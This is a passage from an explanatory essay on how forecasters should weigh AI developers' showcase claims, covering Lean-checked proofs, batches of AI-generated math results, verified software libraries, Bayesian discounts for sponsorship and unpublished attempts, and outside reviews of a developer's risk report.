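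The famous cases are better evidence of how demonstrations go wrong. In most of them, rerunning the original test would probably have produced the same result. Watson would have agreed with the doctors who trained it, Epic's tool would have done well by Epic's definition of sepsis, and GPT-4's multiple-choice score did hold up. The problems were in the choice of cases, the measure of success or the wording of the claim. So a successful rerun, the cheapest of the six tests, should not reassure a customer much.

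To estimate how often developers' claims fail, a forecaster needs a sample of cases that weren't chosen because they were well known. Donahue's 194 pairs of benchmark scores are one such sample. Another comes from researchers at Northwell Health, who searched for every outside test of Epic's prediction tools and found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients. TechTarget reports that the average AUC was 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.79 for a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate. This sample may still be skewed, because hospitals may be more likely to test a tool they already distrust, and journals may prefer surprising results.

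## Results that can be checked without trusting the developer

If outsiders can verify a result directly, it hardly matters who paid for it. The mathematicians who verified OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture didn't need to know the company's motives. Most showcases are harder to check than a proof, and parts of some are impossible to check.

### Five kinds of result, from most to least checkable

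| Kind of result | What an outsider can do | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof through independent checking programs | That the formal statement means what the announcement says |
| Code run against outside tests | Run the code and write new tests for it | That the tests cover what matters |
| Answers to unpublished problems | Repeat the test, if whoever holds the problems agrees | That the problems stayed secret and the answer key is right |
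| Expert judgment | Ask other experts to judge the same work | That the experts were competent, impartial and saw typical work |
| A customer's reported savings | Ask for the records | The records, and the customer's guess at what the work would otherwise have cost |

A single announcement can belong in several rows. In the invented billing example, an outsider could run the new software against the old tests but could not check the 40% saving in labor.

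The order is only a rough guide, because a good check of one kind can be better than a poor check of another. Claude's C compiler, for example, passed nearly all the tests in most standard suites but still had basic bugs. Keeping FrontierMath's problems unpublished made cheating harder, but it also meant few people could notice the errors in them.

### What Lean checked in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

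On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

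There were good reasons for suspicion. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge worked for Claude's developer, and he published 17 million lines of code in the language Lean but no paper. Experts could not make sense of his short outline of the argument. One told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

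A proof in Lean has to spell out every step, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was very slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor and ran to 500,000 lines.

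A claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any such proof.

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem? Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody at Anthropic had to write a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published an account of it 16 months earlier.
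2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. Could the proof be exploiting a flaw in Lean? Lean has had at least one flaw that might have let a false proof through. Several other checking programs, written in different programming languages, therefore examined the proof too. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

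A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib maintainers certified in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof met all four conditions.

For other results, it can be much harder to tell whether the code proves what the paper claims. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports in a post on Xena that, of 290 results with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that the code verified the whole paper when it verified only part.

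### Who confirmed it, and what the shorter version added

The community's certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's code also proves a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. Two mathematicians checked both proofs. Sutherland (2026) of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that independent kernels accepted the proof. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process it because they didn't support one construction in the code, but a newer version of one accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo compiled the code separately and also found no errors, as reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

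Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That tie matters very little here, although it would be worrying in most evaluations. Other people got the same results, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the work with the files and instructions Sutherland posted. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on a large machine.

An outsider who is free in principle to check a result may still need the developer's help to do it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a bigger machine.

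On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, with theorem statements identical to the originals. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels in a run of about five hours, and all six accepted it. The rewrite is far easier for mathematicians to check and study, though it did not make the theorem more certain.

It also showed that line count is a poor measure of achievement. The second proof establishes the same theorems in less than a 200th of the space, so a forecaster who was impressed by 17 million lines was partly impressed by unnecessary length. The same caution applies to showcases that emphasize how much code the agents wrote.

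In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't studied the proofs himself. He is right that most people will be trusting somebody, but the discount should depend on whether they are trusting the developer. The people who wrote the statement in Mathlib and the checking programs did not need Anthropic's proof to succeed, and a mistake by any one of them would probably have shown up in somebody else's check.

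### What the check leaves open

Checking the proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how the proof was produced, which most forecasts depend on.

The most important gap in the evidence is how much human guidance Claude received. Claude must have written nearly all of the code, since 17 million lines would take people about 680 years of labor at the pace of the Kepler project. It is much harder to say who contributed which ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI, unlike other recent results. Alpöge himself wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It isn't obvious in which direction to correct his account, since he might be tempted to understate the AI's share as a mathematician or overstate it as an employee of the AI's developer.

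OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a report that contrasts those results with Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude. The October results are less famous but better evidence of what a model can do for a non-specialist.

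A Lean file can't show what the work cost or how many other problems the developer tried. At least one failure is public. Howlett wrote in August 2026, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude had fallen short of proving the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Failures like this matter when estimating how often a mathematician working with Claude will settle a famous problem.

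OpenAI gave more of this information in October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which promised statistics on attempted problems and said that the average result used about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the success rate for full solutions is about 6%.

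Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. This estimate seems to leave out the failures. If each of the other 3,600 or so problems used as much computing, the cost per published result would be about 11 times higher. The average is also a poor guide to the cost of the most celebrated result in the release, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, because OpenAI did not produce it by its standard procedure.

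These figures are much better than none, but outsiders can check only the numerator of the 9%. Anyone can examine the 372 results, but only OpenAI knows whether the 4,000 includes every problem it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* points out that outsiders can't run the model. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The large difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on which problems the company counts.

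### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software can have machine-checked proofs too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project announced in October with a partner called Theorem. Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse), in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. This kind of work used to take so much labor that few people attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

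Outsiders can check these proofs as they checked Alpöge's, so Anthropic's stake in the project is no reason to doubt that the 123 libraries have the properties it proved. It is much less clear what the proofs show about other software, because here the developer and its partner had far more say in what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis had a fixed meaning long before Anthropic existed, but somebody had to choose the libraries, properties and range of inputs for the software project.

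One of the proofs shows how much these choices matter. It establishes that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee is valuable because ordinary tests cover only a sample of those inputs. But it applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, and a larger input might still cause a crash. A program without memory errors can also give wrong answers, as when billing software charges every customer the wrong tax.

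The seL4 team proved that its code does what the specification requires, which is a much stronger property than the absence of memory errors. So the comparison with seL4 doesn't show that Claude can now do 123 times as much as that team did.

A proof written after a repair applies only to the repaired code, so it does not cover companies still running the old version.

A forecaster estimating how often Claude can verify a library would need to know how many libraries Claude tried and how the team picked them. A customer would also want to know how much expert help each proof needed and whether the inputs to its own software fall within the size limits.

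### Which claims a check settles

Checking a product removes the need to discount the existence claim, but not the rate and field claims. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. If a theorem were false, a proof that passes all these checks would be almost impossible, whoever paid for the work, so a tie to the developer can barely change the likelihood ratio. But a system with a low success rate could still produce one valid proof if the developer made enough attempts or supplied enough help, and the developer controls both.

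When the existence claim is about the AI and not just the product, the rule applies only if it is implausible that people did the work themselves. That is easy to accept for millions of lines of Lean, but harder for a ten-line proof or a short program, where a reader still has to trust someone's account of who wrote it.

Several checked results in a row are some evidence about the rate. OpenAI announced a machine-checked result about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 and its partial Riemann result in October, and Alpöge's proof followed in November. A forecaster who treated each result as isolated would be discounting too much.

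A series of successes appears unbroken only because nobody announces the failures in between, so its strength as evidence still depends on the number of attempts. In the earlier example, a reliable system succeeds half the time and an unreliable one succeeds 5% of the time. With 20 attempts, the reliable system is only about 1.6 times as likely to produce at least one success, but nearly 400 times as likely to produce at least five. With 100 attempts, it is less than twice as likely to produce at least five.

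The successes may also depend on one another. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's paper on whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If either of those results fails, so does the paper's argument, but someone simply counting successes would have counted all three as separate evidence.

A public list of problems can provide a denominator when a developer doesn't disclose how many problems it tried. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. If the proofs hold and the list wasn't adjusted afterwards, OpenAI solved 18% of the problems, even if it tried all 500. Undisclosed failures can't lower that figure, because it already counts every other problem on the list as a failure. The figure doesn't measure success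 per attempt, since the model may have tried some problems many times.

However, a success rate established this way shouldn't be carried over to ordinary work. An agent writing a proof in Lean can check each draft and see at once whether a step fails, which probably makes success more likely as well as easier to confirm. Asana gave much the same explanation of why its test migration suited an agent. Few jobs in a company come with a check that good, and an agent that has proved a hundred theorems may still do badly at work where nobody can tell it when it has made a mistake.

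## Putting the discounted evidence into a forecast

Nobody can check the invented billing report the way a computer checks a proof, so a forecaster has to combine it with the results other people get when they try the same thing. After the allowance for hidden attempts, the forecaster's probability that the agents are reliable was 36%. Reliable agents here finish half of such projects, and unreliable ones finish one in twenty.

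### Five outside attempts

Suppose five other firms try to move their own billing software, all five publish the result, and two succeed. A reliable system would produce exactly two successes in five attempts 31% of the time, and an unreliable one 2.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 14.6, which raises the probability that the system is reliable from 36% to 89%. If none of the five succeeds, the ratio is about 0.04 and the probability falls to 2%.

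| Successes in five attempts | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 36% | Belief without the showcase, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 14.6 | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 277 | 99% | 99% |

The last column shows that the showcase matters little once the outside results are included. Each outside success multiplies the odds by 10 (0.5 divided by 0.05), and each failure multiplies them by 0.526 (0.5 divided by 0.95). The showcase success multiplies them by only 2.23, because it could have been the one good result out of 20. The five outside firms also reported their failures, so their results could have lowered anyone's belief almost to zero, while a developer that publishes only successes can never lower it.

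Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the showcase firm and the outside firms had the same chance of success, but the showcase firm probably had a better one because it had two of the developer's engineers and free usage. For a firm without that help, the right figure is between the last two columns.

The 89% also depends on there being only two possibilities. A system that finishes one project in five would produce two successes in five attempts about 20% of the time, not much less often than the reliable system would. With two successes in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 5% to 85%. The forecaster can be fairly sure that the agents are better than the unreliable system, but much less sure that they are as good as the reliable one.

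If the two possibilities are good enough for a rough forecast, the next outside firm has about a 45% chance of success (0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.05).

### The size of the saving

How much labor the agents save when they finish is a separate question from whether they finish. The claimed saving in the showcase was 40%. Dividing by 1.5, the ratio from drug trials, gives 27%, and dividing by 1.7, the ratio from education, gives 24%. Nobody has measured an equivalent ratio for AI showcases, so about 25% is a placeholder.

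The sponsorship discount also assumes the firm's baseline is accurate. Suppose the original plan was for 100 weeks of labor and the project took 60. If a realistic plan would have been 80 weeks, the saving was 25% before the discount, and about 17% after dividing by 1.5. Applying both corrections doesn't double count, because the 1.5 ratio comes from drug trials, which have real comparison groups, so it doesn't account for an inflated plan.

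With a 25% saving and a 45% chance of success, the expected saving is about 11% of the planned labor. If a failed attempt wastes 10% of the planned labor, the expected saving drops to about 6%, before the firm pays for any usage. Even a successful project may not save enough to cover its usage bill. At $300,000 a year per engineer, a 25% saving covers $500,000 of usage only if the original plan required nearly seven engineer-years, compared with about four at the advertised 40%.

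### Counting the same bias twice

A forecaster who has divided the 40% by 1.5 would usually be wrong to cut it again on the grounds that the developer probably publicized its best customer. Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs suggests that unpublished trials explain most of the sponsorship effect, so the 1.5 already includes a correction for hidden attempts.

The overlap matters most when the forecaster learns something about the number of attempts. If the developer registered the billing project in advance and can show that it was the only one, the forecaster should remove the part of the 1.5 that accounts for unpublished results. Oostrom's middle estimate was that unpublished trials account for about half of the effect, which leaves a ratio of about 1.25 and a saving of 32%. Her highest estimate, 90%, leaves a ratio of about 1.05 and a saving of 38%.

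A forecaster can make the opposite mistake with probabilities and count the same evidence twice. The billing report had a likelihood ratio of 2 after allowing for the firm's ties, and 2.23 after allowing for hidden attempts. Both ratios are based on the same announcement, but they test slightly different hypotheses. Multiplying them would bring the forecast to 53%, as if the firm had reported two successes.

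### Several showcases from one developer

Developers usually publish more than one customer story. If the billing developer publishes three, each with a ratio of 2.23, and the forecaster treats them as independent, the forecaster's belief rises from 20% to 74%. Ten stories would raise it to 99.9%. That is too high if the same two engineers visited all ten customers, because the stories are then not independent.

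Suppose there is a 40% chance that those engineers can make almost any well-chosen project succeed, even with a system that is unreliable in other hands. An unreliable system would then produce a full set of good stories at least 40% of the time. A reliable system would produce one at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for the whole set can't exceed 2.5, and belief that the system is reliable can't rise above 38%, however many stories the developer publishes. One success at a firm the engineers never visited would be stronger evidence than all the later stories combined.

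It therefore helps to look for a single fact that could explain all the showcase results. In the Bun rewrite and the C compiler project, for instance, Anthropic staff gave agents a large body of tests to work against. Together, the two projects are good evidence about projects with such tests, but the second adds very little to the first as evidence about projects without them.

### Reasons for a lighter discount

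So far we have assumed that the outside results are accurate, but outsiders make mistakes too. In its guidelines, ARC Evals (now METR) distinguishes real failures from "spurious" ones, which have little to do with what the model can do and are easy to fix. For example, an agent's software might cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent might submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. ARC Evals tells evaluators to fix such failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. It describes these recommendations as informed guesses, not tested rules.

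Five failures are weaker evidence if they might share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all five outside firms used a harness with the same fatal flaw and would have failed whatever the model could do. Zero successes then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.27 instead of 0.04, and belief falls from 36% to 13% instead of 2%. A forecaster who reads about a string of failures should therefore check whether the testers investigated why the agents failed.

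The guidelines are for judging risk, where the concern is what a model could do when skilled people use it. But for a buyer, if ordinary firms will use the same flawed harness, its failures are evidence against the field claim, though not against the existence claim.

Outsiders may also be testing the wrong model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best at the time. Outside tests of Anthropic's public models would have missed whatever Model 2 could do. But Anthropic had no plan to release it, so its abilities were a poor guide to what customers could soon buy.

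The most common reason for discounting a showcase is that ordinary users can't afford the same conditions. That may stop being true, or may never have been true. Cursor's FastRender browser took a swarm of agents and about 1.6 million lines of code. In response to the publicity, one of its sharpest critics, embedding-shapes, built a browser with a single Codex agent in three days and 20,000 lines. Willison (2026) opened his own blog in it and found everything in the right place, though one image was missing.

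Willison had thought a browser would require an elaborate system of many agents and millions of lines of code. When FastRender appeared, he wrote that his forecast of a mostly AI-built browser by 2029 might have been off by three years. Eight days later, after trying the small browser, he kept the 2029 date but raised the standard to a production-grade browser built by a small team using AI.

The small browser is a basic page renderer, and Willison called its builder a talented engineer, so it doesn't show what an average programmer could do. But models can't have improved much in eight days, so the swarm was probably never necessary for a browser of this quality. Anyone who discounted FastRender because of its large token bill did so over a cost that one engineer could mostly avoid. It also matters that the new evidence came from someone with good reason to belittle Cursor's result.

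### When a developer's figure is too low

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, which also read a private version, found that the company had been less sure than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

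The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because 2 was close to a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, and the public wording placed an uncertain estimate firmly on the safe side of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

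Developers can err downward as well as upward, so a forecaster should consider which way to adjust a figure. A company gains from a high figure when it is selling a model. In a risk report, a high figure can bring new obligations and bad publicity, so a low one may suit the company better. Automatically lowering every developer's figure would have made Anthropic's understatement worse. That understatement may have been an honest mistake, since the company believed its estimate was probably too high.

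METR's own estimate is far from exact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, found that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes these figures.

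METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These ties seem minor compared with Anthropic's right to redact, which it used on most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Some well-informed outsiders had expected much less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that the pattern is much harder to see from public models alone. Skeptical forecasts therefore need as much checking as developers' claims, although Greenblatt's upper figure is still within the range METR considers possible.

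In informal polls from the same investigation, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is roughly consistent with overall AI progress going twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If that matters as much as their labor, the labor has to speed up by the square of that two-to-threefold increase, or four to nine times. The requirement rises to perhaps ten times as the easy ideas run out. On this account, treating the staff's 12 as the speedup in AI progress would overstate it by a factor of six,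 even if every employee had answered accurately.

### How doctors discount a sponsor

People may not adjust their discounts to the quality of the evidence. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes an experiment that Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published in 2012, with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor read three summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and chest pain. The trial's rigor and funding varied at random. Each summary either named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or didn't mention a funder.

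The doctors recognized good methods and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But when a company had funded it, they rated the same trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality studies by similar amounts. This worried his team. They thought a trial's credibility should depend largely on its rigor, not its funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

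NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors' skepticism. The summaries of rigorous trials described randomization, blinding, large samples and long follow-up. Those features don't show whether the company had left other trials unpublished, switched to a more favorable outcome or compared its drug with a weak rival.

This defense is mostly right, because much of the sponsorship effect seems to come from unpublished trials. Double-blinding doesn't address that problem, so it wouldn't justify a doctor dropping the discount, though registration would have been a reason to drop most of it.

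Applying the same discount to all evidence from subsidized projects is clearly a mistake when some of that evidence is protected from the sponsor's influence. The discount exists to correct for that influence, so a machine-checked proof should get a smaller one than a customer's estimate of its own savings.

It isn't certain that most doctors behave this way. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of a summary of an invented trial. Mentioning company funding changed the rating by only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. A favorable result lowered it by 0.81 points. The psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results, but they didn't apply this belief to the summary. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding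 source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence of a large effect.

The Dutch result looks sensible, because people who know that disappointing trials go unpublished should trust favorable results a little less. But they should trust them less still when the sponsor decides what to publish. Readers of AI announcements could be making either mistake, and the easiest way to notice is to write down the size of the discount and the reason for it.

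### Whether revenue confirms the claims

Some forecasters prefer sales to showcases as evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favorite "benchmark". Anyone can write an impressive announcement, but customers spend their own money and can leave. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion about three months later. Some commentators took this as confirmation that its models had become far more useful, and thought that Mythos, announced but not yet publicly released, could bring in hundreds of billions.

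Skeptics reply that a model announcement is advertising aimed at customers and investors, and that revenue means little while developers sell usage below cost. Their best evidence is how much some headline figures shrink on inspection. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos turned known flaws into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the previous model. But the test left out some of the browser's defenses, and Mythos nearly always relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

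The skeptics are right that the 72% is misleading as a claim about the field, though it is fair as an existence claim. Their general description of announcements fits the facts less well. Anthropic ran the harder test itself, which a company interested only in advertising would be unlikely to do. METR's finding also counts against the idea that the reported progress is mostly hype, although the finding rests partly on benchmarks, which many skeptics distrust.

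Subsidies are a weaker reason to discount a purchase as evidence than they seem. If a firm pays $100,000 for usage that costs the developer $300,000, the purchase is still good evidence that the firm expects at least $100,000 of value. It isn't evidence that the firm would pay the full cost, so it supports a field claim only while the low price lasts.

Revenue has other, more serious problems as evidence. It can triple because three times as many firms are trying the product, or because agents use more tokens on each task, with no change in how often they succeed. Buyers can also misjudge the product. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower, and they might have paid for it. Renewals are therefore better evidence than first purchases. Sales of one model can't confirm a developer's claims about another that isn't yet for sale.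 The forecast of hundreds of billions for Mythos assumed that its abilities were as described, so it could not also be evidence for them.

Total revenue is reasonable evidence that AI is useful for whatever people are already buying it for, but very weak evidence about moving billing software. It would be much more helpful to know how many firms that received free usage for one migration later paid list price for a second. If 12 out of 20 did, a forecaster should take that more seriously than any number of customer stories. If only one did, the free usage was probably a large part of the attraction.

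### Keeping a scored record

The ratios of 1.5 and 1.7 will remain guesses about AI until forecasters compare enough showcases with what happened afterwards. A forecaster can start with a list in which each entry has the date, the developer, the ties, the model version, a guess at the number of attempts and a forecast that somebody else could judge. For the billing example, with the five outside attempts already included, the list might contain these forecasts (the 95% is invented).

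| Claim | Forecast | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents moved the first firm's software, with help | 95% | An outsider runs the new software against the old tests within three months |
| The next outside firm finishes without the developer's help | 45% | The first attempt that starts after the date of the entry |
| Labor saved by firms that finish | 25% | Time records, compared with plans the firms fixed beforehand |

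Wording a forecast takes more work than the arithmetic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction at all, and puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. The post first had to supply its own definition of powerful AI, because otherwise both sides could claim afterwards to have been right.

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. To find out whether a discount helps, the forecaster should record a probability with the discount and one without it for every showcase.

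A forecaster might give each of 20 showcases like the billing one a 71% probability of holding up assuming a single attempt, and 36% after allowing for hidden attempts. If six of the 20 hold up, the average Brier score is 0.38 without the discount and 0.21 with it, so the discount made the forecast much better. If 12 hold up, the scores are 0.25 without the discount and 0.30 with it, so the discount was too large.

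The sizes of claimed gains need a different correction. For each showcase with a later independent result, the forecaster divides the claimed gain by the measured one. Suppose the typical ratio across ten such cases is 1.25. A forecaster who gives the borrowed ratio of 1.5 about as much weight as those ten cases would use a ratio roughly halfway between the two, 1.37. Dividing the billing firm's 40% by 1.37 gives about 29%.

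A record of showcases can be as biased as the showcases themselves. If the forecaster adds a project only after it becomes controversial, failures will be overrepresented and the discount will become too large. It is safer to enter every showcase from a fixed list of developers on the day it appears. Many will never get an independent test. The forecaster should mark those as unresolved and keep count of them, since developers may be quicker to help outsiders repeat results they expect to hold up.

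Each entry also needs two checks. One uses the original model and shows whether the developer exaggerated. The other uses whatever model is current a year later and shows whether the discount would have misled somebody planning ahead, as it would have for the browser. ARC Evals similarly recommends that evaluators compare their projections with how well agents eventually did.

If 12 of the 20 entries hold up, the standard error on that 60% is about 11 percentage points, so the forecaster should adjust the discount only part of the way. Separate discounts for each developer would require far more entries, but separate discounts for existence claims and field claims are worth trying early because they should differ so much.
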